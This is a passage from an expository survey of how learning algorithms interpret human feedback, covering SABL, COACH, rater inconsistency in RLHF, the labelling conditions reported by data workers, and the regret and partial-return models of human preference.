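Their algorithm SABL (strategy-aware Bayesian learning) puts these probabilities into Bayes' rule. For a reward-focused trainer with μ₊ = 0.1, μ₋ = 0.9 and ε = 0.05 (values the researchers used in simulations), the chance of silence is 0.14 after a right action and 0.86 after a wrong one. When a rat appears at the top for the first time, each of the four directions has a 25 per cent chance of being the right one. If the dog runs up and the trainer does nothing, SABL multiplies the probability of "up" by 0.14 and the probabilities of the other three directions by 0.86, then rescales all four to add up to 1. "Up" falls to 5 per cent, and the others rise to 32 per cent each.

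If the trainer is punishment-focused, μ₊ and μ₋ swap values, and the same silence raises the probability of "up" to 67 per cent. If the trainer is balanced, both are 0.1, so silence is equally likely after right and wrong actions and "up" stays at 25 per cent. Explicit praise is much less ambiguous. It raises "up" to 86 per cent under all three strategies, because a right action is 19 times as likely to be praised as a wrong one.

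SABL needs someone to specify the trainer's strategy in advance. A second algorithm, I-SABL (inferring SABL), estimates it during training. Suppose it starts by treating those three strategies as equally likely. The first two times a rat comes from the left, the dog runs up and then right, and gets no response. The third time, it runs left and the trainer praises it. Most likely, left is correct and this trainer ignores mistakes. Calculating over every combination of strategy and correct direction gives a 98 per cent probability that she is reward-focused. If she is then silent when the dog runs up towards a rat at the top, the probability that "up" is correct falls to about 5 per cent, just as it would if someone had specified her strategy in advance.

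The version that people trained considered every value of μ₊ and μ₋ from 0 to 1, which takes more computation. It begins with a guess at the right actions, weighs the possible strategies by how well they fit that guess and the trainer's responses, and uses the result to improve the guess. It repeats this until the guess stops changing. In each round it picks, for every situation, the action with the highest value of

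a × (rewards − punishments) + b × silences

where the three counts are the responses to that action so far. The weight b is negative when the trainer seems to be silent mainly after mistakes, and positive when she seems to be silent mainly after right actions.

In the first volunteer study, SABL learned the right response to all 12 positions in 53 per cent of sessions, compared with 17 and 19 per cent for two algorithms that averaged the feedback as numbers. This is good evidence for treating a press as information about the right action. It is not evidence for interpreting silence, because SABL assumed a balanced trainer and so ignored it. The second study did test the use of silence, and I-SABL learned the whole task in 50 per cent of sessions, compared with 23 per cent for SABL. Conditions were favourable to I-SABL, since about three quarters of the sessions began with a reward-focused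 strategy.

In simulations, I-SABL needed about 69 steps to identify what a reward-focused trainer wanted, compared with 153 for SABL set for a balanced trainer. When the researchers set SABL for a punishment-focused trainer instead, it failed in most runs because it treated the reward-focused trainer's silence after each mistake as approval. With a balanced trainer, I-SABL was as fast as SABL.

A designer could instead tell trainers how the program will interpret their silence. Cederborg, Grover and colleagues tried this in *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers*. Their 26 volunteers judged recorded moves in the game Pac-Man, and were silent about 30 per cent of the time. They first judged the moves without any instruction about silence. The researchers then told some of them that Pac-Man would take silence to mean it had made no mistake, and the rest that it would take silence to mean it could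 have done better. Everyone then judged the same moves again, mirrored so that the videos looked new.

On the harder of the two boards, a learner using the original feedback averaged 413 points, and one with no teacher averaged 354. The average was 371 with feedback from people who thought silence meant "good" and 410 with feedback from the other group. So accurately explaining a learning rule could make the data worse, at least with this wording, which also told people to press "correct" only when they were sure the action was the best one.

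Cederborg and colleagues also found that the learner did better when it counted silence as approval, even if the trainers believed silence meant disapproval. This may be weak evidence of what people mean by silence. The recorded moves were better than random, so labelling them all "good" also worked better than labelling them all "bad".

All this assumes silence follows some strategy, but chatbot users may be silent because commenting is hard. Participants in *Feedback by Design* (2026) described knowing an answer was wrong but struggling to explain why.

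### Progress

One of the dog's trainers told Loftin and colleagues about rewarding every right response at first, then only some once the dog was improving. Whether this trainer rewarded a right response therefore depended on how well the dog was already doing.

In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) tested whether people judge the same action differently depending on what the learner did before. They asked online workers to train a dog to reach a yellow tile as quickly as possible without crossing a green area. They told each worker that earlier training had left the dog "bad", "alright" or "good" at this, and showed examples. The bad dog walked straight across the green, the alright dog took an unnecessarily long way round, and the good dog took the shortest permitted route. Each worker then watched three walks, of which the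 first two matched the description. On the third, every dog took the long way round.

The first step of that third walk was therefore the same for everyone. On a slider from −50 to 50, workers who had seen the bad dog gave that step an average of +9.8, compared with −18.3 from those who had seen the alright dog and −10.8 from those who had seen the good dog. Both negative averages differed significantly from the positive one, but not from each other.

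The result fits the idea that people reward improvement, though not perfectly. The alright dog was doing exactly what it had done twice before, so trainers who judged only the change should have put the slider near 0, and those who saw the good dog get worse should have given the lowest score. Perhaps the trainers of the alright dog were losing patience, or were comparing it with the best route. The experiment clearly shows that feedback depends on the learner's earlier behaviour, but not that it measures the size of the improvement.

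MacGlashan and colleagues propose the *advantage* as a model of this kind of feedback:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Here Q(s, a) is the return from taking action a and then following the current policy, rather than the best one. V(s) is the average of these Q-values, weighted by how often the learner takes each action. Suppose the route across the green has a Q-value of 2, the long way round 6 and the shortest permitted route 10. For a dog that almost always crosses the green, V is about 2, so the long way has an advantage of about +4. The advantage of the long way is about 0 for a dog that almost always takes it, and about −4 for a dog that almost always takes the shortest permitted route.

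The advantage also shrinks as an action becomes habitual. If the dog takes the shortest route with probability p and otherwise crosses the green, the shortest route has an advantage of 8 × (1 − p). That is 4 when p is one half, 0.8 when p is 0.9, and 0 when the dog always takes the shortest route. A trainer who gave feedback according to the advantage would therefore stop praising the dog for an action it had fully learned.

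COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), the algorithm that they built on this idea, changes the policy directly after each response:

change in θ = α × f × ∇π(s, a) / π(s, a)

The policy's adjustable numbers are θ, the step size is α, and the trainer's feedback is f. The probability of the action just taken is π(s, a), and ∇π(s, a) is the direction in which to move θ to make that action more likely. Praise moves θ in that direction, and punishment moves it the opposite way. Dividing by π(s, a) keeps common actions from gaining probability just because they are taken more often. If f is 0, θ doesn't change, so the trainer can stop praising an action without undoing what the AI has learned.

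Other algorithms in this family estimate the advantage with a second component, the critic. COACH uses the trainer's feedback instead. If her feedback equals the advantage on average, the changes move the policy towards a higher return until no small change can improve it, a point called a *local optimum*.

In TAMER, weak praise can make a behaviour less likely. MacGlashan and colleagues demonstrated this on a small wheeled robot. They used many rapid rewards to teach it to stay still when it saw a ball, and then to move forward when it saw only a cylinder. When they showed it both objects, it correctly stayed still, but after they gave it a single reward for this, it moved forward. The single reward was smaller than the total from the earlier burst, so TAMER lowered the reward it predicted for staying still below the reward it predicted for moving. In COACH, any positive feedback for staying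 still makes staying still more likely.

COACH also learned all five behaviours the researchers tried on this robot, each in under two minutes, while TAMER failed at the two that combined earlier lessons. But the trainer was one of the researchers, who deliberately varied and reduced the praise in ways that suited COACH. The demonstration is therefore much weaker evidence of how COACH would perform with untrained people than of what it can do with a trainer who understands it.

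Several studies have found that people give less feedback as the learner improves. Cobot, a program that started conversations and word games in an online community called LambdaMOO, received 3,171 rewards and punishments from 254 users over five months. Isbell, Shelton and colleagues report in *Cobot* that the program's average reward fell over that time, even though it had learned the preferences of users who expressed clear ones. They suggest that satisfied users stopped responding and that others got bored. In *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2020), feedback to a TAMER learner rose early in training and then fell sharply. Sophie's trainers seem to be an exception, but they chose when to stop, and many may have stopped before their feedback would have fallen.

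A decline in feedback doesn't by itself show that trainers are responding to progress, because they may be tired. MacGlashan and colleagues acknowledge this, but all the workers in their dog experiment had watched the same number of walks, so fatigue can't explain why one group praised the step and the others punished it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) describes a longer training session in which the trainer gave more feedback again when the learner forgot part of the task, and almost none once it was behaving correctly. A trainer who was only tired would have been less likely to start again. In most long sessions, though, fatigue and satisfaction probably both reduce feedback.

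### What an adapted algorithm has to assume about people

There are good practical reasons to adapt the algorithm. I-SABL more than doubled the share of sessions in which the dog learned the whole task, without anyone having to explain anything to the trainers. In the Pac-Man experiment, ordinary people's feedback produced better results than feedback from a simulated teacher that knew a winning strategy. The simulated teacher rejected every other way to win, while people accepted several. The algorithm assumed only that people usually approve of good actions and disapprove of bad ones, and they did so often enough for it to work.

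More detailed assumptions about the trainer can conflict with one another. I-SABL assumes that a trainer keeps to one strategy and that her response to an action doesn't depend on the learner's current policy, whereas COACH assumes that her response does depend on it. The difference matters most when a trainer praises generously at first and then stops because she is satisfied. COACH leaves the policy unchanged when she goes silent, but SABL, if set for a reward-focused trainer, would treat her silence as criticism. With the numbers used above, one press of praise raises the probability of "up" from 25 to 86 per cent, and two silences then lower it to 14. I-SABL could revise its estimate of her strategy, but it fits a single strategy to the whole session. In about 15 per cent of sessions in Loftin and colleagues' first volunteer study, the trainer used a different strategy in the second half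 than in the first.

One response is to look for an algorithm that works with several kinds of feedback. In *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021) showed that the original COACH can settle on a poor policy if the trainer marks actions as right or wrong, or rewards only their immediate results. They proved that their variant, E-COACH, which discounts later feedback, converges with both of these kinds of feedback, and with feedback based on the advantage, if the trainer is consistent.

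However, E-COACH achieves this by maximising the discounted sum of the feedback, so making the algorithm more tolerant in one respect has brought back the problem of adding up praise. The proof for right-or-wrong marking assumes that a learner can go on earning marks forever, but the simulated dog's walk ends at the house. If a right step earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0, entering the house from the last tile is worth 1, while stepping back and forth in front of it is worth about 50 with a discount factor of 0.99.

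No algorithm can identify every meaning from the presses alone. A +1 after Sophie puts down the eggs could be praise for that action, encouragement, a hint about the bowl, or recognition of an improvement on the last attempt. More presses help only if these meanings produce different patterns of feedback. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (2026) warns against treating such signals as interchangeable, and adds that a system should recognise when it cannot represent what a person is trying to teach. Separate buttons reduce the ambiguity, but the trainer must understand what each one is for.

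Even an algorithm that interprets a trainer's feedback correctly may depend on what she believes about the learner. A trainer would need to know the learner's current policy to give COACH the feedback it is designed for, but MacGlashan and colleagues point out that she can only estimate that policy from the actions she sees. A dog that chooses at random between two routes has a one in eight chance of taking the correct one three times in a row. If the trainer then concludes that the dog has learned the way and stops praising it, COACH will not change the policy, and the dog will keep choosing at random.

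## How missing instructions make feedback inconsistent

When one person trains one learner, a program like I-SABL may be able to infer that person's habits from the pattern of button presses. RLHF combines the choices of dozens or hundreds of people in a single reward model, and those people may follow quite different rules. If nobody has told them what to judge by, their choices will conflict, and the harm depends on why.

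Suppose trainers compare two answers to a medical question. Answer A is accurate but curt, and answer B is friendly but contains a mistake. The developer wants accuracy but tells trainers only to pick the better answer. A trainer may make a *slip*, choosing A in the morning and B when the same pair comes up in the afternoon. Or the trainers may have *split criteria*, with some consistently judging accuracy and others consistently judging tone. They may also have a *shared misreading*, in which everyone assumes that the developer wants the friendliest answer.

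### What each fault costs

Let P be the share of choices that would go to A if every trainer judged accuracy and made no slips. Some pairs are hard to judge, so P is rarely 1. If slips reverse each choice with probability e, the share of recorded choices for A is

recorded share = P(1 − e) + (1 − P)e = (1 − 2e)P + e

When P is 0.9 and e is 0.2, the recorded share is 0.74, so A still ranks above the other answer. Slips move every share towards one half, but never past it as long as e is below one half, so the order of the two answers stays the same.

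Because of slips, the developer needs more labels. For a nearly even choice, the number needed rises by a factor of 1/(1 − 2e)², which is about 2.8 when e is 0.2. If 55 per cent of careful choices favour A, about 270 labels will give the right majority 95 per cent of the time. Slips at that rate lower the share to 53 per cent, and the developer then needs about 750 labels for the same confidence. The factor is larger for lopsided choices, roughly six when P is 0.9, because near-unanimous labels are very informative and slips make them much less unanimous.

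Slips also shrink the differences between scores. In the Bradley–Terry model, an answer that wins a 0.9 share of comparisons against another scores 2.2 points higher, while a share of 0.74 corresponds to a gap of only 1.05. With e at 0.2, no answer can win more than 80 per cent of its comparisons, so a perfect answer would seem at most 1.4 points better than gibberish. A preference model that allows for slips can restore the size of the gap, but the developer still needs the extra labels. Christiano and colleagues used such a model and assumed that people answer at random a tenth of the time, which is the same as setting e to 0.05.

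A trainer's slips average out only if they are unrelated to the content of the answers. A tired trainer who starts picking the shorter answer also contradicts herself, but her errors favour short answers, so they don't average out.

Split criteria are more serious. Suppose 60 per cent of the trainers judge tone, and pick B nine times in ten. The recorded share for A is now

0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.42

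so the majority has reversed. Collecting more data only makes the wrong result more certain. With 11 labels, A would still win 29 per cent of the time by luck, but with 101 labels it would win only 5 per cent of the time. A minority can also reverse the result if its preference is stronger. If the mistake in B is hard to spot, people judging accuracy may favour A by only 60 to 40. A then loses as soon as more than a fifth of the trainers judge tone.

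If all the trainers share the same misreading, they all judge tone and pick A only 10 per cent of the time. The table compares the cases, assuming that each choice is independent and that even a careful trainer picks A only nine times in ten.

| What the trainers do | Choices for A | Two trainers agree | One trainer, asked twice, agrees with herself | More data favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge accuracy, no slips | 90% | 82% | 82% | A |
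| Judge accuracy, slip 20% of the time | 74% | 62% | 62% | A, more slowly |
| Split: 60% judge tone | 42% | 51% | 82% | B |
| All judge tone | 10% | 82% | 82% | B |

Trainers agree less often when they make careless mistakes, but also when they judge by different criteria. A developer who measures only agreement might therefore mistake different criteria for carelessness and order more labels. The developer can tell the two apart by showing the same trainer the same pair twice, provided she doesn't remember her first choice. Neither measuring agreement nor repeating pairs would reveal a misunderstanding that all the trainers share, because people who all judge tone can agree just as often as people who all judge accuracy. To find a shared misunderstanding, the developer has to compare the trainers' choices with their own on some of the same pairs, or ask the trainers what they were judging.

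### When the learner acts on each mistake

The arithmetic for slips also depends on the program averaging many labels before using them. A learner that follows each piece of advice immediately can handle far fewer mistakes. In *Improving interactive reinforcement learning*, Cruz, Magg and colleagues (2019) simulated a robot that cleans a table with a sponge and has to move a cup out of the way. The robot earned 1 for finishing, lost 1 for a mistake that ruined the attempt, such as trying to pick up an object when its hand was full, and lost 0.01 for every other step. The trainer was another program that had already learned the task, and it told the robot what to do next about a quarter of the time. The researchers varied how often this advice was right.

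When the advice was right 80 per cent of the time, the robot did about as well as a robot with no trainer. At 95 per cent, it did nearly as well as with perfect advice. When a quarter of the advice was wrong, giving advice more often slightly lowered the robot's reward.

The steep change makes sense because one bad action can end an attempt. If an attempt includes five pieces of advice, the chance that all five are right is 33 per cent when each is 80 per cent likely to be right, and 77 per cent when each is 95 per cent likely. The robot coped better with poor advice if it ignored most of it. Following just a quarter of perfect advice was enough for it to do much better than it would have alone.

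No people took part, and the robot could also learn from its own rewards, so the 80 per cent figure isn't a threshold for human trainers. But the same error rate, which would only make a reward model more expensive to train, was enough here to cancel the benefit of having a trainer.

Cruz and colleagues also found that the best performer was not the best trainer. The cleaning task had two routes, and one candidate trainer had nearly always taken the shorter one, collecting 333 points during its own learning. Another had explored both routes about equally and ended with −13. Robots learned faster and reached a higher reward with the trainer that had explored both, because the higher scorer knew little about situations off its usual route. A trainer with gaps like these makes errors in the same situations every time, so asking it again wouldn't help.

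### Working out whom to trust

If some trainers are more reliable than others, a program can try to learn which ones. Yamagata, McConville and Santos-Rodríguez (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning with Feedback from Multiple Humans with Diverse Skills*, extended the kind of algorithm that Cederborg and colleagues used with Pac-Man. Each trainer calls an action "right" or "wrong", and has a reliability C, the probability that her verdict is correct. When she calls an action right, the program multiplies the odds that it is the best one, compared with any alternative, by

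C / (1 − C)

When a trainer approves an action, the program multiplies the odds that the action is right by the ratio of her chance of being right to her chance of being wrong. This ratio is 9 for a trainer who is right 90 per cent of the time, 4 for one who is right 80 per cent of the time, and 1 for one who is right half the time. For a trainer who is right only 20 per cent of the time, it is one quarter, so her approval counts against the action. When she calls an action wrong, the program divides by the same ratio, so her disapproval counts in the action's favour. If the program knows how often she is right, it can learn as much from her as from a trainer who is right 80 per cent of the time.

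To estimate C, the program starts with a value of 0.5 and guesses which action is best in each situation. It then counts how many of the trainer's verdicts match those guesses, revises C, and repeats. Yamagata and colleagues tested this on a small Pac-Man board with eight simulated trainers, whose reliability ranged from 0.2 to 0.9 and who each gave feedback about a fifth of the time. The estimates settled on the true values, and a learner using them outperformed both one with no trainers and one that assumed every trainer was right 80 per cent of the time. In tests with a single trainer, that fixed assumption severely impaired learning when it was wrong.

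This success depends on the game's own score. The program guesses the best action from the rewards Pac-Man has collected as well as the trainers' verdicts. From the verdicts alone, it couldn't tell which of two actions was better, because they would fit just as well with most trainers being right and a few perverse as with the reverse.

RLHF usually has no such score to check against, since developers use it for qualities that they can't easily program. A program could instead treat most trainers as reliable. In the medical example, it would then treat the 40 per cent who judged accuracy as unreliable, and might even reverse their choices. Giving each trainer a single reliability estimate is also crude, because someone who judges tone is reliable whenever the friendlier answer is also the more accurate one. Yamagata and colleagues suggest estimating reliability separately for different groups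 of situations.

### Thirty-six reasonable ways to score a robot

People can share a goal, understand the task and score consistently, and still disagree, but a reliability estimate treats disagreement as a sign that somebody is wrong. Georgiou, Wang and colleagues showed that such disagreement is possible using the card game Set in *When Teaching A Robot, People Employ Different Feedback Strategies* (2025). Each card has four features (number, shape, colour and fill), each with three possible values. Three cards make a "set" if, on every feature, they are all the same or all different. Each board in the experiment had 12 cards and only one set, so just one of the 220 possible three-card selections was correct.

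The researchers asked 36 people, mostly students, to help a robot learn the game. After each selection, the participant gave the robot a score from 1 ("very poor") to 10 ("excellent"). The researchers didn't tell them how to choose a score. Participants knew the robot would not change during the session but that their feedback would help it learn later. Each person saw the same eight boards, and the robot followed a script in which it made several failed selections before finding the set.

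Participants tried each board themselves first, and in 173 of 288 attempts they could not find the set within a minute. The screen then showed them the answer, so they could judge the robot even on boards they hadn't solved. A board's difficulty had no detectable effect on the scores they gave the robot (r = 0.01), so they don't seem to have graded it more leniently on hard boards.

They agreed about success, which earned 9.87 on average. Failures averaged 4.20, with a wide spread. There were two obvious ways to give partial credit for a failure. A participant could count how many of the three chosen cards belonged to the solution, or how many of the four features obeyed the rule for a set. On one board these counts moved in opposite directions:

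| Robot's selection | Cards from the solution | Features that obey the rule |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 3 |
| Second | 1 | 2 |
| Third | 2 | 1 |
| Fourth (the set) | 3 | 4 |

Over the three failures, someone counting cards saw steady progress, and someone counting features saw the robot getting worse.

For each participant, Georgiou and colleagues fitted a formula that predicted the score from the two counts:

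score = constant + (weight × cards) + (weight × features)

On average, these formulas explained 84 per cent of the variation in a person's scores, and even the worst explained 61 per cent. So each person applied fairly stable rules, but the rules differed from person to person. Nine people gave significant weight only to the cards, seven only to the features, and 20 to both. Their explanations in interviews afterwards matched the formulas.

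The researchers then tested how well each strategy would teach a neural network. Training a network on raw boards takes far more scores than 36 people can give in an hour, so the researchers used each person's formula to score 10 million artificial boards and trained a separate network on each set of scores. Each board had eight cards and 56 possible selections. Each network predicted a score for every selection and chose the one with the highest score.

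On 1,000 new boards, the networks found the set 62.9 per cent of the time on average. The best network found it every time and the worst found it 3.2 per cent of the time, compared with 1.8 per cent for guessing. The standard deviation was 41 percentage points, so large that many of the networks must have been close to one extreme or the other.

Some strategies were much harder for this network to learn from than others. Scoring mistakes can't explain the difference, because the formulas scored every board consistently. None of the strategies was wrong about the game, either. A selection with three correct cards also has four correct features, and it is the solution. Anyone who gives credit for either count therefore scores the solution highest, and a network that predicted those scores perfectly would never lose.

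One likely reason is that the counts require different amounts of work. The network can count matching features from the three chosen cards alone, but to count how many of them belong to the solution, it has to find the solution among all eight cards. The experiment did not test this explanation, and a different network might favour different strategies.

People who knew more about machine learning (p = 0.13), knew more about AI in general (p = 0.25) or had played Set before (p = 0.27) did not produce significantly better strategies. Only 12 participants said they knew machine learning well or fairly well, so the study could have missed a moderate advantage. Still, trainers wouldn't know from general knowledge of the field which form of partial credit this network could learn from. The designer could find that out by running simulations and then tell trainers which count to use. Georgiou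 and colleagues did not test whether people would follow such an instruction, or whether it would help.

The researchers also trained one network per person, so their results don't show what happens when a developer mixes everyone's scores. The solution would still score highest after mixing, because every reasonable strategy ranks it first. But people who train language models mostly compare imperfect answers. If asked to choose between the robot's first and third selections, the people who counted features would pick the first and the people who counted cards would pick the third. This is the same reversal as in the medical example, and it happens even though everyone understands the game and wants the robot to win.

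Unlike choices, scores also depend on how each person uses the scale. Some participants used as few as four of the ten numbers while others used all ten, so a 5 from one person may not mean the same as a 5 from another.

### Two approaches to instructions in 2022

Anthropic, which develops Claude, mostly let its early crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit when giving feedback, as Bai, Jones and colleagues explain in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). By contrast, when OpenAI trained InstructGPT the same year, Ouyang and colleagues screened their contractors with a test, wrote detailed instructions for each task, and answered questions in a shared chat room.

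Anthropic's and OpenAI's agreement rates measure different things, so OpenAI's higher rate is not clear evidence that detailed instructions help. Anthropic reported that its crowdworkers agreed with its researchers about 63 per cent of the time, while OpenAI reported that its contractors agreed with one another about 73 per cent of the time. If all the trainers in the medical example judged tone, they would agree with one another 82 per cent of the time but with a researcher who judged accuracy only 18 per cent of the time.

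OpenAI had also chosen its contractors partly because their rankings matched those of its researchers, whereas Anthropic did not filter its workers by agreement. The two companies' workers also compared answers from different models, and trainers agree much less often when the answers are close in quality. If P is the chance that each trainer picks the better answer, two careful trainers agree 82 per cent of the time when P is 0.9, but only about 50 per cent of the time when P is 0.55, however good their instructions are. To measure the effect of instructions, a company would have to give the same pairs of answers to similar people and vary only the instructions.

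Trainers can also agree with each other and still produce bad data. A detailed guide can get trainers who were using different criteria to use the same one, which helps if the guide describes what the developer wants. If it doesn't, the trainers agree more often but share the same misunderstanding.

### What raters say about their instructions

Recent evidence about working instructions comes largely from the raters. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, by AWU-CWA and TechEquity, combines a survey of 160 data workers in the United States, carried out between April and July 2025, with 15 interviews. AWU-CWA, a union that organises workers at Google's parent company, Alphabet, and its contractors, has an interest in showing that conditions are bad. Its press release for the survey, *Data Workers Behind The Big Tech AI Boom* (2025), presents the findings as matters that should concern policymakers.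 The survey reached people through social media and worker networks, so dissatisfied workers may have been more likely to answer.

Only 14 per cent of respondents said their employer's metrics for staying in good standing were completely clear. Half found them somewhat unclear, and 36 per cent very unclear. The question was about how employers judge workers, so it doesn't show that 86 per cent of raters lacked clear criteria for judging an AI's answers. The two problems are related, though, because some workers said employers rejected their work without explanation. A rater in that position knows that something was wrong but not which part of her judgement to change, so she may start guessing what the checker wants.

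Asked about their training, 15 per cent of respondents called it highly effective, 49 per cent moderately effective and 36 per cent not effective. Forty-six per cent said that, several times a week or more, they received tasks they weren't adequately trained for. A rater in Texas said she was required to be 97 per cent accurate, but her guidance documents didn't cover the range of answers she had to judge. A fact checker in Florida complained of instructions that went through three or four revisions in a row, and guessed that poor instructions caused 75 per cent of all poor or unusable work, though that figure is one worker's impression.

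Deadlines are another possible explanation for inconsistent feedback. Among workers with a target time for each task, more than half said the target was often too short to do the task accurately. Hurrying leads to careless mistakes, and unclear guidelines lead people to judge by different criteria. The survey collected no ratings, so it can't show how much of either occurred.

Varsha Bansal interviewed ten current and former employees of GlobalLogic, a contractor that rates the output of Google's AI products, for a *Guardian* investigation that Casilli (2025) republished in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing*. One rater, who chose between pairs of answers according to written guidelines, said the guidelines changed too fast for raters to apply them consistently, and that raters weren't told what their work was for.

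Another rater, Rachael Sawyer, said the rules on racial slurs changed in February 2025. Before then, she said, the model was not allowed to use them at all. Afterward, it could repeat a slur the user had typed but could not introduce one. A document GlobalLogic sent to raters in April 2025 drew the same distinction for hate speech and other harmful material. Google told Bansal that its policies on hate speech had not changed.

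If Sawyer's account is right, one rater in January and another in March could each have followed their instructions perfectly and given the same answer opposite labels. A developer who pooled those labels would be mixing judgments based on different criteria. Recording which version of the guidelines applied to each label would let the developer separate them.

Some instructions may also have led raters to guess more often. Raters working on Google's Gemini could at first skip questions outside their expertise. In December 2024, Google told its contractors that raters should instead judge the parts they understood and add a note about what they didn't know. One rater said he recently had to check the accuracy of answers about astrophysics and mathematics, though he had no knowledge of either. Google could limit the damage by giving less weight to ratings with such notes.

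The same investigation describes a practice that could hide inconsistency. When two raters disagreed, they met to resolve the difference, but one worker said that in practice "the more domineering of the two bullied the other into changing their answers". Suppose each rater is right 74 per cent of the time, as in the example with slips, so that they disagree on about 38 per cent of the pairs. If forcefulness has nothing to do with accuracy, the more forceful rater is right in half of those disagreements, and the final answers are still right 74 per cent of the time. The company has paid for two ratings and a meeting but gained no accuracy over a single rater. If it records both ratings after the meeting, they agree perfectly, which removes the evidence of a problem. A meeting in which the better argument wins could improve accuracy, and Casilli says that such collaboration can increase it.

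How much this affects Gemini is uncertain. Google said that raters' scores are one of many measures of how well its systems work and "do not directly impact our algorithms or models". Inconsistent ratings could still mislead the people who decide which version of a model to release.

*Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) describes leaked OpenAI guides for the hundreds of contractors who rate ChatGPT's answers to real users. One guide defines an excellent response as one that understands what the user intends, gives helpful and accurate assistance, and is "clear, natural and appropriately warm". This is much more specific than "pick the better answer" because it includes both accuracy and tone. But the definition doesn't specify how to weigh warmth against accuracy, so on its own it would not settle the choice between the curt medical answer and the friendly one. Raters must also judge how much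 warmth is appropriate, and they may disagree about when it becomes flattery, which matters because they are supposed to make ChatGPT less sycophantic.

The procedure may improve consistency more than the definition does. Contractors read the user's prompt and summarise what they think the user is asking for before they rate and criticise a set of answers. If two contractors rate the same answer differently, their summaries can show whether they understood the request differently, or understood it the same way but judged the answer by different criteria.

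## Vague goals: what a trainer is asked when asked which is better

A trainer can know her guidelines by heart and still be unsure what "which is better?" means. When she compares two clips of a robot, she might be judging what the robot gained in each, how well it chose its moves, or how good a position it ended up in. Researchers have written these readings as formulas, which can rank the same two clips differently.

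### The van, the coins and the tunnel

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues study the three readings using a delivery van on a grid. Each move subtracts 1 point, each coin adds 1, and reaching the goal adds 50 and ends the trip. Suppose the van starts 10 moves from the goal. On path A, it takes three moves directly away from the goal and collects the only two coins on the map. On path B, it takes three moves towards the goal.

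The *partial return* is the sum of the rewards inside the clip:

partial return = r₀ + r₁ + r₂ + …

Path A scores −3 + 2 = −1 and path B scores −3, so A is better. Most RLHF algorithms assume this reading.

The other two readings also count what the van could still earn. Let V*(s) be the most points that a perfect driver could expect to collect from position s onwards. That is 40 at the start (50 for the goal, minus 10 moves), 37 at the end of path A and 43 at the end of path B. Then

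change in expected return = partial return + V*(end) − V*(start)

which is −1 + 37 − 40 = −4 for path A and −3 + 43 − 40 = 0 for path B. Now B is better.

*Regret* measures how far the van's decisions fell short of perfect ones:

regret = the sum, over all moves, of V*(s) − Q*(s, a)

Here Q*(s, a) is the Q-value of a move, assuming perfect driving afterwards. Each move away from the goal wastes 2 points, one for the move and one for undoing it, and each coin wins 1 back. Path A therefore has a regret of 3 × 2 − 2 = 4. Path B wastes nothing, so its regret is 0, and B is better again. (The advantage that COACH uses is similar, but it compares an action with the learner's current policy instead of the best possible one.)

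Regret is the change in expected return with the sign reversed as long as every move has a certain outcome, but the two can differ when outcomes depend on luck. Suppose there is a tunnel eight moves from the goal. Half the time, a van that enters it comes out one move from the goal. The other half, it comes out on top of a sheep, which gives a reward of −50 and ends the trip. On path C, the van takes two moves towards the goal, enters the tunnel and is lucky. Entering was worth −1 + ½ × 49 − ½ × 50 = −1.5, while driving on was worth 42, so the regret is 43.5. But the van is now one move from the goal, and its expected return has risen by 6, counting the three moves it made.

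| Path | Partial return | Regret (lower is better) | Change in expected return |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: away from the goal, two coins | **−1** | 4 | −4 |
| B: towards the goal | −3 | **0** | 0 |
| C: lucky trip through the tunnel | −3 | 43.5 | **+6** |

The differences are large enough to matter for training. If the Bradley–Terry formula uses partial return as the score, a trainer has an 88 per cent chance of choosing A over B. If it uses negated regret, the chance is 2 per cent.

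### Which reading people use

*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) compared partial return with regret using choices from 50 online workers. The workers learned the van game, with its rewards described as dollar amounts, and practised driving. Each then compared 40 to 50 pairs of clips, which gave 1,812 usable choices in total.

Regret predicted the choices better than partial return, but neither predicted them closely. On choices kept out of the fitting, the average cross-entropy loss was 0.57 for regret, 0.62 for partial return and 0.69 for a coin toss. These losses correspond to average probabilities of about 57, 54 and 50 per cent for the choices people actually made. Workers could also call two clips equally good, which adds some loss that no formula could remove. Knox and colleagues tested the difference more directly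 by looking at pairs with the same difference in partial return. People still tended to choose the clip that did more for the van's position.

Every move in this game had a fixed outcome, so the experiment can't show whether people were judging decisions or prospects. It was also a fairly hard test for regret, because a trainer can only judge by regret if she can recognise good play, and the researchers designed the map so that bad moves were easy to spot but the best moves were not.

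Using the wrong formula mostly meant that the learner needed more data. When learners trained on about 180 choices or more, both formulas led to near-perfect driving. With roughly 18 to 90 choices, regret did so more often than partial return. But the researchers had collected a second batch of comparisons purely to improve partial return's results, and without that batch it produced driving worse than random moves.

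The 2022 paper also proves that choices based on partial return may not reveal which behaviour is best, however many a developer collects. Suppose a safe move gives 0, and a gamble has an equal chance of losing 10 or winning a prize. The gamble is worth taking only if the prize is more than 10, but a trainer who compares points and never makes mistakes will rank the prize first, the safe move second and the loss last, whether the prize is 9 or 11. A trainer who judged by regret would approve of the gamble at 11, even in a clip where it lost, and disapprove at 9. A few mistakes would help the learner in the first case, because more frequent mix-ups between two outcomes show that they are close in value.

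### What the learner gets from the wrong reading

If people judge by regret and the algorithm assumes partial return, it will look for rewards that give the chosen clips the higher totals. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, show that it ends up with an estimate of the *optimal advantage*, Q*(s, a) − V*(s), which is the regret of a single move with the sign reversed. For the van, that gives:

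| Move | Reward in the game | Reward the algorithm learns |
|---|---|---|
| Towards the goal | −1 | 0 |
| Away from the goal, with a coin | 0 | −1 |
| Away from the goal, no coin | −1 | −2 |
| Last move, into the goal | +49 | 0 |

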